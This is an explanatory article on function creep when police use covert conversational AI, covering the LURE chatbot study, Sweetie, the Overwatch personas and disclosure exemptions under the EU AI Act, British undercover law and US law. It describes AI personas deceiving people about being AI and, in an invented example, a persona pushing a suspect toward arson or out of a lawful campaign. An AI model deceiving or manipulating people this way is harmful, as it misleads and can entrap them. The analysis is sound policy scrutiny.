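# Function creep when covert AI is licensed for crime prevention

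## What are covert conversational AI and function creep?

Covert conversational AI is an AI system that exchanges messages with people who have not been told that it is an AI, or that it works for an authority. Police forces want such systems for undercover work online, where until recently an officer had to pose as a child or a customer. Some laws that require operators to tell people when they are dealing with a machine include a disclosure exemption, which frees certain AI systems from this duty. The European Union's AI Act has one for the detection, prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime. Critics of these exemptions fear function creep, the gradual, contestable spread of a power or technology beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. For example, a system that a legislature allowed for catching child abusers could later be used to monitor a protest movement's group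 chat, and then to argue with its members.

*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LURE, which runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. LURE poses as a customer for paid video sex chats on the messaging app Telegram, a trade that criminals use as a front for fraud and blackmail. It queried Telegram's directory bots for channels advertising the service and followed links from one channel to the next. The model judged which accounts seemed to be selling and passed doubtful ones to a human. The chatbot then messaged the sellers with a simple enquiry and kept talking until it had a price or a way to pay.

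The team found 120 suspected sellers and wrote to 53 of them. Fifteen never answered, eight broke off early, and thirty disclosed at least one payment method, which a detective could follow up. Yao and colleagues count those thirty conversations as successes for the AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a median of three rounds, since a seller who sends the same payment code to every enquirer has little reason to wonder who is asking. The payment details are useful either way. The researchers, who were not police, read every message before sending it, and they acknowledge that this precaution kept the experiment small.

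Some police work reported as AI falls outside the definition of covert conversational AI. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out*, reported the arrest of a man who went to meet an "AI persona" he believed was a 15-year-old boy. AI generated the photos, but the man had been messaging an undercover officer, according to court records in CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*. Officers in Connecticut use software that makes their own faces look younger so that they don't have to use a real child's picture, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*. A human can hold only so many conversations. Covert conversational AI removes that limit, and both the case for it and much of the worry about it start from this.

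### Asking and pushing

Elicitation is conversation meant to obtain information from a person, while persuasion is meant to change what a person believes, feels or does. The two differ only slightly, as an invented example shows.

A police force runs a persona called Maya. A persona is an invented identity, with a name, history and manner, under which an officer or AI system talks to people. Maya is a 24-year-old student who opposes a new quarry. Tom, who really does oppose it, has posted that somebody ought to burn down the site office, and Maya writes to ask whether he means it. He says he does, and that two friends have bought petrol. Maya asks which night. So far the police have used only elicitation. Then Tom writes that he is having second thoughts, and Maya answers that the others are counting on him. That reply is persuasion, and if Tom sets the fire, his lawyer will plead entrapment,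 which is when the state induces someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed.

Suppose Maya had instead told Tom that he was right to hesitate, that the campaign attracts hotheads, and that he would be happier out of it. Hardly anyone objects to police talking a man out of arson, but this message would also encourage him to leave the campaign, which is none of their business. A message the next month could try only to get him out of the campaign.

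The line is not always clear, because a persona has to win some trust before anyone confides in it. A workable test is whether the operator would consider the conversation a success if the person revealed everything but did not change in any way. The operator would for Maya's questions, but not for either of the replies to Tom's doubts.

Lawyers had to draw such a line for Sweetie, a virtual ten-year-old Filipino girl that the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes launched in 2013 to find adults who pay children for sex acts on webcam. Human operators ran the first version, and a chatbot later took over the conversations. Leiden University (2016), whose legal scholars studied the chatbot, reported that it could not approach chat-room users itself or encourage online sex with a user who was not soliciting it. Both conditions guard against persuading people to offend, but they don't cover persuading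 people not to, which the designers wanted. The bookseller Ex Libris, describing a book on the project, says the chatbot's tasks included sending messages that warn potential offenders of the legal consequences. Such warnings may be sound policy, but they gave a tool for gathering evidence a second purpose, which was to change people's behaviour.

### The police case

Sweetie's first run is a strong argument for automating this work. According to The Week's *Meet Sweetie*, four researchers in Amsterdam operated the figure by hand for ten weeks, talked with about 20,000 people and identified 1,000 who were willing to pay. Until then, the article says, only six people had ever been convicted of the crime. The Asser Institute's *Sweetie 2.0* explains that live-streamed abuse produces few traces and often crosses borders, so a record made inside the chat may be the only evidence. That record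 can also support a prosecution, since Ilina Georgieva at Leiden found that in 13 of 18 countries an attempt to have sex with a virtual child can be punishable because the user believes the child is real. But the first Sweetie needed police officers to take part in the chats, and there were too many offenders for that.

Ordinary stings also attract large numbers of people. In April 2026, investigators in Douglas County, Colorado, posed as 14-year-old girls in online adverts and received hundreds of replies, according to Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026). Two days' work produced ten criminal cases, and five men came to a hotel expecting to meet a child. A small team of detectives cannot hold hundreds of conversations at once, but some people who replied no doubt lost interest on their own, so the gap between replies and cases does not measure what a chatbot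 would have added.

AI has meanwhile added to the workload. Reports of AI-generated explicit content targeting children rose from 6,835 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, according to Click2Houston's *AI fueling new wave of online child exploitation* (2025). The figure counts reports, not offenders or victims, and many of them require sorting files rather than talking to suspects. The increase supports the case for covert AI indirectly, because detectives sorting files are not running stings. Blackmail is more directly relevant because it happens in the chat itself. Yao and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023, with at least 20 suicides.

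Covert AI can also be used in chats where no officer speaks the language, such as Arabic. According to Liberty Nation's account of WIRED's reporting, Overwatch, a commercial product for police, includes a persona for child-trafficking cases and another, the child of Yemeni immigrants, who speaks the Sanaani dialect. It is unclear whether that persona would fool anyone from Sanaa, and an officer who doesn't know the dialect cannot check what the system writes on the force's behalf.

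### What makes an expansion "creep"

Police tools often acquire new uses, and people usually don't call this function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor at Tilburg University, had earlier been a partner in the Leiden University study of the Sweetie chatbot. He defined function creep as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

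In this definition, a system's proper activity is what it is there to do. A transformative change makes the new use different in kind, but because the change is imperceptible, people can take the new use for more of the same. For Koops, function creep, unlike innovation, causes concern partly because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged the change in kind, so a discussion that ought to have taken place has not. This makes the change contestable but not necessarily wrong, and people may well accept it once they have had that discussion.

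On this account, a police force that quietly classes a protest group under "prevention of crime" is engaged in function creep, even if it has a decent reason. A force that openly asks parliament for permission to dissuade suspects through chatbots is not, however bad the idea. Function creep happens most easily where legal wording can be stretched to cover a new use. A use that plainly breaks the law is illegal, and a court can say so. Koops had data-processing systems in mind, but the definition also fits legal powers fairly well, and with covert AI the power and the system tend to grow together.

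In reply to Koops, an essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that repurposing is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, since the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, also treats creep as inherent in innovation, and wants governments to weigh risks and benefits openly, with citizens as the counterweight. If they are right, anyone drafting a licence for covert AI should assume from the start that somebody will try to extend it. Prins's remedy would be hard to apply here, because citizens cannot act as a counterweight to an operation that depends on their not knowing about it.

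### How one permission leads to the next

Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) describes many separate ways in which a popular decision can make a second one significantly more likely, though some supporters of the first oppose the second. Several of these work even when anyone can state the difference between the two decisions.

Volokh sets out falling cost in more detail than any other route. His example is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps, with the tapes soon wiped and no face recognition. In his invented electorate, 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras only with those limits, and 60% would like face recognition and permanent archives as well. However, 30% of the voters in each pro-camera group think the equipment costs too much, so the limited scheme passes with 56% (14% plus 42%), while the full version would have failed with 42%.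 A few years later, with the cameras already paid for, the full version passes with 60%, though nobody's principles have changed. The voters who wanted cameras with limits have helped to bring about a system without them. Volokh counts experience and legal powers as costs too, and both fit covert AI. Once an agency has bought the software, trained its staff and won its first test cases, it can aim the same system at a new group for little more than the price of a new persona.

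Function creep can also happen through changes in public attitudes. People don't have time to study every question, so they take the existence of a law as some evidence that its assumptions are sound. Volokh expects this most where the public has no strong prior view and the subject seems to call for experts, and both conditions apply to undercover chatbots.

The third relevant route he describes is a series of small steps. Voters ignore minor changes, reporters would rather cover something new than the sixth step in a sequence, and opponents keep quiet for fear of looking petty. For example, it is hard to get angry about an amendment that adds one offence to a list of twelve.

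None of this proves that a slide will happen. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, argues that one step makes the next more likely but not inevitable, and Volokh concedes that historians can seldom tell whether the first step caused the second. A first step can also rouse opposition and make the second harder. Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges and largely left out executive decisions, whereas a police force can change its targets without a vote. The arguments about cost and small steps should still apply fairly well to police decisions, but public attitudes matter less when the public does not hear of the change.

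Some expansions may be justified, however. Volokh points out that societies accept police departments even though some have led to police states. A trial can teach people that their first fears were mistaken, so growing acceptance may reflect learning rather than desensitisation. If a legislature allowed covert AI against child abuse, published the results, held hearings and then voted to extend it to investment fraud, Koops's complaint would not apply. But Volokh warns that a policy's backers usually have a leading part in judging it and tend to judge it favourably, so the published results may be biased.

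He adds that fear of a second step can defeat a first step that most people think useful, so firmly barring the second makes the first easier to pass. Those who want covert AI used in child-abuse cases therefore have their own reason to want strict limits on it.

### Four directions of spread

Permission to use covert AI can expand to new targets, purposes and users, or to lower thresholds, and one expansion may involve several of these changes at once.

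New targets are kinds of people the permission was not meant to cover. Overwatch is the obvious warning. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes police using it to talk to people they suspect of being anything from violent sex criminals to vaguely defined "protesters".

New purposes include the shift from eliciting information to persuading people, as in Maya's replies to Tom. People with no political aims can start this shift. Yao and colleagues, for example, want chatbots to collect payment details and also waste scammers' time until scamming is no longer profitable, which is an attempt to change behaviour.

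New users are people or organisations outside the group that first held the power. Dozens of American civilian groups already pose as children online, arrange to meet suspects and livestream the meetings, according to The Daily Chronicle's *As 'child predator hunters' go viral, states grapple with the risks* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Minor Persona Used to Expose Suspected Pedophile in France* (2026) describes a streamer who used an AI-generated adolescent face and voice to draw a 66-year-old former sports teacher into explicit conversation, after which the police detained the man. The streamer was working without police permission.

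An agency lowers its thresholds when it begins or continues a conversation on weaker suspicion, for a less serious offence, with approval from someone more junior or with less human checking. Writing to a named suspect requires some reason to suspect him, but the Douglas County advert required none because the suspects identified themselves by answering. The technology puts the most pressure on human checking, because reading each message by hand limited LURE to 53 conversations. An agency that stopped reading the messages could talk to thousands of people without changing its targets, purpose or users.

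## When may authorities use AI without disclosing it?

The most explicit rule is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Article 50(1) requires makers of chatbots to let people know that they are talking to a machine, but exempts systems that a law authorises for fighting crime. Britain and the United States have no such general duty, so their police need no exemption, and any limit has to come from the law on undercover operations or an agency's own policy.

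### Article 50(1) clause by clause

Providers must design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The duty therefore falls on the company that sells an undercover chatbot, not on the police force that buys it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a force that builds its own chatbot as a provider too. The Commission, the EU's executive, approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but police lawyers will have little else to rely on until a case reaches the Court.

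Ordinary providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A prominent notice before the first message is usually enough, but a notice only in the terms and conditions is not. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks for someone, must disclose on whose behalf it acts. If these rules applied to Maya, the invented persona in the quarry campaign, the first message to Tom would have to state that it came from a police chatbot.

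Providers can skip the notice where a reasonably observant person would recognise that they are dealing with an AI. Undercover police can't use this exception, because their AI personas work only if people don't recognise them. They rely instead on a separate exemption for systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". The exemption sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, so graffiti qualifies as well as child abuse. The word "prevent" also extends it to systems used on people who have not committed an offence, and a force that wanted to watch a protest group would most likely rely on that word.

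The exemption is subject to "appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties". Neither the Act nor the guidelines list these safeguards, and it is unclear who the third parties are. They could be only bystanders, such as the other members of a group chat, or also include the person the chatbot is talking to. The broader reading seems better because the disclosure duty exists to protect that person, but a government could defend the narrower one.

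Personas usually need pictures, which other paragraphs of Article 50 cover. Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark AI-generated images and text so that software can detect them, and paragraph 4 requires deployers, the people or bodies that use a system, to disclose deep fakes. Both paragraphs have a crime-related exemption, and neither exemption mentions safeguards in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

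A system that the public can use to report a crime must always disclose that it is an AI. The Commission's examples are chatbots on police websites, telephone hotlines, banks' fraud portals, and virtual assistants that take witness statements. Police have no suspect to deceive in these cases, and a victim who mistakes the software for an officer may believe someone is already acting on the report.

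All of this has applied since 2 August 2026, including to chatbots that were already on the market. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026 but left paragraph 1 unchanged. The law firm Sidley's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that the only delay to Article 50 concerned the marking of AI-generated content by existing systems, and that this delay ended on 2 December 2026. A provider that breaches the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but this is difficult for people who believe they were chatting to a student rather than an AI.

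### The "AI-undercover agent"

The Commission's guidelines make clear that the exemption covers covert conversational AI. Their first example of an exempt system is an "AI-undercover agent". The Commission also mentions systems that investigators control and use to communicate with people who "may be involved in criminal activities", which is a low threshold.

The authorising law can be a Union or national law. It must clearly specify the purposes and circumstances of permitted use and provide safeguards. It does not have to name or authorise particular AI systems, provided that their use generally falls within the activity the law allows. The Commission bases this on the Act's "technology neutral approach". The approach is also practical, because a law that named products would soon be out of date and need repeated amendment.

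However, on this reading a government can treat a statute that parliament passed with human officers in mind as permission for software that talks to thousands of people. No minister would need to start the discussion that Koops wants, because the law would nominally cover the new activity already. Each country's courts would have to decide whether an old statute on undercover work is clear enough about "circumstances" to authorise chatbots, and they may not all agree.

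The Commission also extends the exemption beyond the police to other Union and national public authorities, if a law authorises them to use the system against crime. A benefits office that investigates fraud could run an undisclosed AI persona if national law allowed it. More authorities can thus use the exemption without an amendment to the Act.

The Commission looks at each deployment separately when a system does both undercover and ordinary work. A police force may hide that a chatbot is AI when it talks to suspected fraudsters, but must disclose this when the same chatbot answers residents' questions. On paper, this is a barrier to function creep, because a force that used an exempt persona against a lawful campaign, when it was not targeting any offence, would lose the exemption for that deployment.

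The disclosure duty binds the provider, but only the police force knows what each conversation is for. The provider can do little more than build in a notice that the force can switch off. The purpose can also change mid-conversation, as it did between Maya and Tom, and no provider could be expected to notice.

### What changed after the May draft

The European Commission published a draft in May 2026 and took comments until 3 June. In the draft, it expected the authorising law to specify the AI system as well as the purposes and circumstances. The Commission later removed this requirement, which would probably have meant that many governments needed new legislation before using a chatbot undercover. The removal loosened the rule and is the most important change for function creep.

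Other changes tightened the exemption. The draft had extended it to "private actors, such as security companies or financial institutions", while the final version mentions only public authorities. But Article 50(1) exempts systems regardless of who runs them, so a bank backed by a national law could still argue that it qualifies. The passage on systems with several uses is also new.

The blogger ava had objected to the draft during the consultation, in *concerning law enforcement exemptions in the draft AI act transparency guidelines*. She accepted that disclosure would ruin some investigations, for example into child exploitation or terrorism, but thought "preventing crime" was too vague to limit the power. She also feared that countries would let banks, telecoms companies and platforms deceive people in the name of fraud prevention. The deletion of private actors partly addresses her objections.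 The Commission did not take up her complaints that the draft set no minimum safeguards and did not require a judge's approval for each use.

She also worried that defendants would not be able to tell whether AI had produced the evidence against them. The final guidelines address this better than the draft did. The Commission now adds that the exemption covers only the duty to inform people during the interaction and does not affect the rules on documenting, disclosing and admitting evidence. A police force may therefore hide the use of a chatbot from a suspect during the chat, but Article 50 gives it no right to hide this from the court.

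### Text that an officer reviews and sends

An authority can also fall outside the duty without an exemption, because Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction between a person and an AI system. The Commission gives the example of a customer service worker who uses an AI tool to help write to customers. The customers are still dealing with the worker. By the same reasoning, Tom is talking to the officer if a model drafts Maya's messages and the officer reads and sends each one.

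Human review would have been an easy loophole in the May draft. The final guidelines add that the mere possibility of review is not enough, and AI-generated replies need disclosure unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the "main interlocutors". A police force that read every message before sending it, as the LURE researchers did, could fairly claim that it need not disclose the AI, but a detective who approved a draft every five seconds could not, or at least should not be able to. The Commission has not said where the line between these cases falls.

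This route deserves more attention than the police exemption has received, because it has no purpose limitation. The exemption requires an authorising law, a connection with crime and some safeguards, none of which is needed when a person reviews the text. Article 50(1) would therefore not stop a ministry's press office from using AI to argue with campaigners under false names, provided that a civil servant read and sent each message. Under Article 50(2), the provider would still have to mark the generated text so that software could detect it, but nobody in the chat would see the mark. The only restraint on this route is the staff time needed to read every conversation.

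The Act has a narrower exclusion for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. If the same system is also put to another use, the disclosure duty applies to it. A police force therefore could not use a university's chatbot for stings and rely on the research exclusion.

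### Limits on an exempt system

The Commission points out that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful. Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain practices, still applies. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reported that these bans took effect on 2 February 2025, with some exceptions for police, such as live facial recognition in serious cases. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has no exception for police.

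The Act's ban on manipulative AI applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. According to the Act's recitals, significant harm means above all serious damage to physical or mental health or to financial interests.

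If Maya answers Tom's doubts by saying that the others are counting on him, and he burns down the office, the conditions plausibly all hold, because a false friend has pushed him into a crime that endangers people and may send him to prison. If she instead persuades him that he would be happier out of the campaign, most of the conditions still hold, but he is healthy, no poorer, and may even be glad of the free evenings. The harm is to his political participation and to the campaign, which has lost a member. Neither fits the recitals' examples well, so the ban is weakest in the case that most worries critics of covert persuasion.

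Read literally, Article 5(1)(a) might also prohibit ordinary elicitation, because a persona is deceptive by design, a suspect who knew the truth would not have confided in it, and prison is a serious harm. The Commission evidently does not read the ban that way, since it gives the "AI-undercover agent" as an example of a legitimate system. A defence lawyer may still make the argument, and the outcome will probably depend on whether lawful punishment counts as harm under the Act.

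Data protection law is better suited to political monitoring. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 requires police to collect personal data for specified purposes. They may reuse the data for another policing purpose only where a law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Any use of sensitive data, which includes political opinions, must be strictly necessary. Nearly every message in a protest group's chat reveals a political opinion, so a force that kept an AI persona there would have to show that it could not do without the material. The Directive does not require police to tell a suspect during an investigation that they are collecting his data, so they can still keep the AI secret under the disclosure exemption.

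EDRi's *Shadow Evaluation Report* (2026) examined how countries apply the Directive, including on strict necessity, and concluded that there was "legal fragmentation and insufficient implementation". EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, campaigns on these issues, but its finding is consistent with the structure of the law. A directive takes effect through national statutes, so the protection varies with the statute.

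Fundamental rights also apply. The EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights protect private life, expression and association, and a state that secretly interferes with them needs a law clear enough for people to foresee when it may do so. This is probably the strongest argument against relying on an undercover statute that predates chatbots. The Convention's right to a fair trial also limits entrapment. Courts mostly enforce these protections after the event, which is why critics care so much about who approves an operation beforehand. Romain Lanneau, co-author of a report announced in Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, complained that police forces will "self-assess the legality of their experiments" with intrusive technologies. Article 50 doesn't change this, because it requires a legal basis but not a judge's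 approval.

### National security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses it, including an intelligence service, a police unit or a private contractor. An authority that uses AI exclusively for national security therefore has no duty under the Act to disclose it, and the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) does not apply either.

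This matters because in several countries a domestic intelligence service watches political groups. Germany's, for example, monitors parties and movements that it considers extremist. The word "exclusively" sets some limit, since a persona that also gathers evidence for a burglary trial falls under the Act. But a state that wanted to keep a chatbot outside the Act would have a strong reason to give it to the security service and use it only there. The Convention on Human Rights and any national law governing the service would still apply.

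eucrim's *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties* describes the Act's exemptions for security uses as "sweeping", and Britain has a similar habit. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that even when governments do regulate AI they continue to exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules. Those who favour AI in espionage also see gaps in the law. The American think tank paper SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), on using AI to work with human spies, has a section on "Legal Ambiguities and Ethical Red Lines".

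### Britain: can a chatbot be a "person"?

British police need authorisation to talk to suspects under a false identity. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines a covert human intelligence source (CHIS) as a person who establishes or maintains a relationship with someone for a covert purpose, such as obtaining information. The grounds for authorisation are wider than in Article 50. As well as crime, they include preventing disorder and protecting public safety and the country's economic well-being, which makes it easier to justify an operation against a protest.

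According to a Home Office factsheet, *Covert Human Intelligence Sources*, an authorisation sets out the purpose of the operation and the expected public benefit, weighs the size of the operation against the gravity of the harm, and explains how the chosen methods will cause the least possible intrusion. The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources Revised Code of Practice* (2022) guides public authorities on these points.

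Both the Act and the factsheet refer to "a person". In British statutes the word normally includes companies and other bodies, but nobody has extended it to software. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the option of giving some AI systems legal personality in future. The commission thought it "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough to warrant this, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reported. A chatbot is therefore very unlikely to be a source in its own right.

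The officer who runs the chatbot could be the source instead. If he chooses the target, writes Maya's instructions and reads the replies, it is natural to say that he maintains the relationship and uses the software as a tool. This becomes harder to say the less he reads. If Maya is one of three hundred personas and he looks only at the conversations that the system flags, he may never have heard of Tom, and it is a stretch to say that he has a relationship with him.

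Close human control takes a conversation outside the EU's duty to disclose but brings it within Britain's rules on undercover work. Under British law, the case for regulation is therefore weakest for the most automated operations, though they reach the most people.

The extra controls on undercover officers have the same problem. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees these powers, explained in an annual report in 2017 that police call an undercover officer a "relevant source" and that additional oversight applies. It described these officers as public authority employees or people with an office, rank or position in a law enforcement agency, which does not fit a chatbot. IPCO's report for 2024 adds that a Judicial Commissioner, one of the judges who review covert powers, must approve the renewal of a relevant source's authorisation at twelve months. There were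 465 authorisations for relevant sources in 2024, including renewals. Judicial Commissioners refused no renewals between 2020 and 2024, which may reflect careful applications or lenient judges. These authorisations can be counted because each concerns an officer, but it is hard to say what would be counted for software that runs three hundred personas.

A force that concluded its chatbot was not a CHIS might turn to directed surveillance, the power to watch or listen to people covertly in a specific investigation. That power was made for observing people and is a poor fit for a chatbot that befriends them. Or the force might decide it needed no authorisation. Human rights law would still apply, and if someone discovered the operation, a judge might well find that it lacked a legal basis.

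Police themselves have a reason to want an authorisation. Sources sometimes have to commit offences to keep their cover, and British law lets an authority permit this in advance. According to the factsheet, that permission requires an underlying authorisation for the source. If a chatbot falls outside the definition of a source, the officers responsible for it could be prosecuted for what it writes.

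Official statements since 2025 have begun to address the problem but have not settled it. IPCO's report for 2024 describes a "Scope of Interest in AI", which covers AI that helps with "the conduct of authorised activity", including off-the-shelf tools. IPCO is particularly concerned that AI may increase the scale and depth of intrusion, and about collateral intrusion, which affects people who are not targets. This framework assumes that an authorisation is in place and does not establish whether a force needs one. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reports that IPCO's technical advisers have also published a set of questions for judging whether an AI model is proportionate. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, the Commissioner did not welcome the growing number of applications or his constrained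 resources, and said that the work now demands more technical expertise.

Authorities can act quickly when AI threatens a prosecution. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* (Thorne, 2026) reports that in October 2026 authorities told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. The concern was the accuracy and provenance of evidence, and covert chat logs will raise the same concern once they reach court.

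### The United States

American law gives police more discretion. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that a confidant will keep his secrets. Police therefore generally do not need a warrant to put an undercover agent into a conversation. That reasoning does not obviously depend on the agent being human.

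State laws on bot disclosure mostly protect customers. California's 2018 law forbids any person to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Its definition of a person includes government agencies, so a covert police bot that tried to influence a local election would break it. A police bot that asked someone about their plans or talked them out of a campaign would not, since neither involves a sale or a vote. The law also applies only to accounts whose posts are all or almost all automated, so it doesn't cover an officer who reviews and sends what a model drafts. Utah's 2024 law and Maine's 2025 law deal with businesses and consumers.

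Agency rules fill little of the gap. The FBI's guidelines on undercover operations bind the FBI, but not the thousands of local forces that might buy a product like Overwatch. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, searched for guidance on police staff who use AI tools without permission and found none from state attorneys general or from the regional centres that share intelligence between agencies. The FBI's June 2026 security policy for criminal justice data mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage on malware. Unapproved chatbots are a different subject from undercover personas, but they are easier to regulate because the rules don't need to be secret. When Connecticut officers began to use software that makes their faces look younger, a trade site covered it in *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*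 and invited readers to vote on whether agencies should embrace the tactic.

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. "Approval" means what the law requires before a conversation starts, and individual forces may require more.

| Who deploys the AI | For what purpose | On whose approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU: police or another public authority, with a chatbot that writes and sends its own messages | To detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute any criminal offence | A Union or national law must authorise the use. The AI Act requires no judge, though national law may |
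| EU: an officer or official who reviews and sends AI drafts | Any, as far as Article 50(1) is concerned | None under Article 50(1). National undercover law may require it |
| EU: a bank or security company | Only crime, and only if a national law authorises it. The final guidelines no longer mention private actors | Unclear |
| EU: any operator of a public tool for reporting crime | Taking reports from the public | Nobody can approve concealment, and the tool must disclose that it is an AI |
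| EU: any body that works exclusively on national security | National security | Whoever national law names. The AI Act does not apply |
| Britain: an officer who controls a chatbot closely | Crime, disorder, national security, public safety and other listed grounds | A senior officer, and a Judicial Commissioner for renewal at twelve months |
| Britain: a chatbot that runs largely by itself | Unclear | Unclear, because the definition of a CHIS requires a person |
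| United States: state and local police | Almost any policing purpose. California forbids deceptive bots that sell things or influence votes | Usually the agency itself |
| United States: the FBI | Investigations that its own guidelines allow | FBI officials, under those guidelines |

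## What covert AI have police and researchers used so far?

American police need the least permission to use covert conversational AI, and more is known about their purchases than about anyone else's. In April 2025, 404 Media and WIRED published an investigation of Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to police departments near the Mexican border. The reporters used public records requests to obtain contracts, internal documents and a sales presentation. These are good evidence of what the company offered and what customers paid, but much weaker evidence of what the software did in use.

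### What Massive Blue offered

Massive Blue markets Overwatch as an "AI-powered force multiplier for public safety" for work on border security, school safety and human trafficking, among other uses. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the software scans social media and other open channels for possible suspects, then adopts a persona and engages them. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, a records request for 404 Media, Koebler asked the Arizona county for manuals on a "Virtual Investigator Protection Service" and a "Realtime active data aggregation reporter". Judging by the names, customers get some protection for their officers and a stream of collected data as well as the conversations.

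The personas have full biographies. Jason is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old, the only child of an Ecuadorian family, who likes anime and hiking and finds it hard to talk to girls. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes Heidi as a lonely, outspoken, divorced activist of 36 from San Francisco who is busy on social media. The persona with Yemeni parents, a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, is a "honeypot", meaning bait, and can use social media and the encrypted messenger Signal. Liberty Nation, citing WIRED, also lists a pimp, escorts, a "college protestor" and an "external recruiter for protests".

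A police force would need different reasons to use Jason and Heidi. An adult who tries to seduce Jason is committing or attempting a serious crime in the chat itself, whereas almost nothing that people would normally say to Heidi is a crime. Officers could justify using Heidi only by naming an offence that they expected her contacts to reveal. The documents describe the people the product is meant to engage as "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists, terms that do not identify an offence.

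The protest recruiter is harder to judge, and only transcripts would show how police used it. If the persona persuaded people to attend who would otherwise have stayed at home, the police would be helping to create the protest they were watching. But the role could also be a pretext for approaching organisers, with the offer of extra people as an excuse to ask about their plans.

By the time the investigation appeared, the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against the war in Gaza. 404 Media cited the revocations as a reason to worry about such tools but did not say that Overwatch had contributed to them. Still, the number of arrests is a poor measure of possible harm, because a foreign student who confided in a persona could lose the right to stay in the country without facing a criminal charge.

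### What Pinal County bought

Massive Blue pitched Overwatch to the Texas Department of Public Safety, among others. Its best-known customer is Pinal County, Arizona, which signed a $360,000 contract. According to Liberty Nation, the contract covered round-the-clock monitoring of web and social media platforms and the "development, deployment, monitoring, and reporting" of up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation.

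Each persona cost $7,200 if the county used all 50, or $36,000 if it used only ten. Both figures are slightly too high, because the package also included general monitoring. Even $36,000 is well below the cost of a detective, who can't work around the clock as a persona can.

The wording reads more like a contract for a service than a licence for software that detectives operate. If so, Massive Blue built and ran the personas and sent reports to the police. The person best placed to notice that Heidi had gone too far may then have worked for the company, which has a commercial interest in showing results.

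The money for Pinal's contract came from the Arizona Department of Public Safety, the state's police agency, through a grant to prevent human trafficking. The department's *Anti-Human Trafficking Grant Fund* (2024) sets out the rules for a round that took applications until September 2024. Pinal already had its contract by then, so an earlier round probably paid for it, perhaps on different terms. In the 2024 round, the legislature provided $8 million for local forces, with a limit of $500,000 each. Forces may buy software, but every expense must "directly combat human trafficking". They don't have to contribute their own money. They must report progress every quarter, and they may evaluate the project themselves.

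This is a kind of purpose limitation, but it applies only to spending. The state receives invoices and progress reports, and the rules do not require transcripts or a list of the people the software contacted. A force could buy 50 personas in good faith to fight trafficking and later give a few of them new biographies, with no extra expense for the state to question.

The county's elected board also learned little. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a supervisor, asked the chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets", according to Criminal Legal News. The deputy also did not want to warn criminals. Massive Blue's founder gave reporters similar reasons and added that disclosure could endanger victims. These are fair reasons not to publish Jason's user name, but they don't seem to justify the company's refusal to say how many arrests Overwatch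 had produced, since that number is unlikely to help a trafficker.

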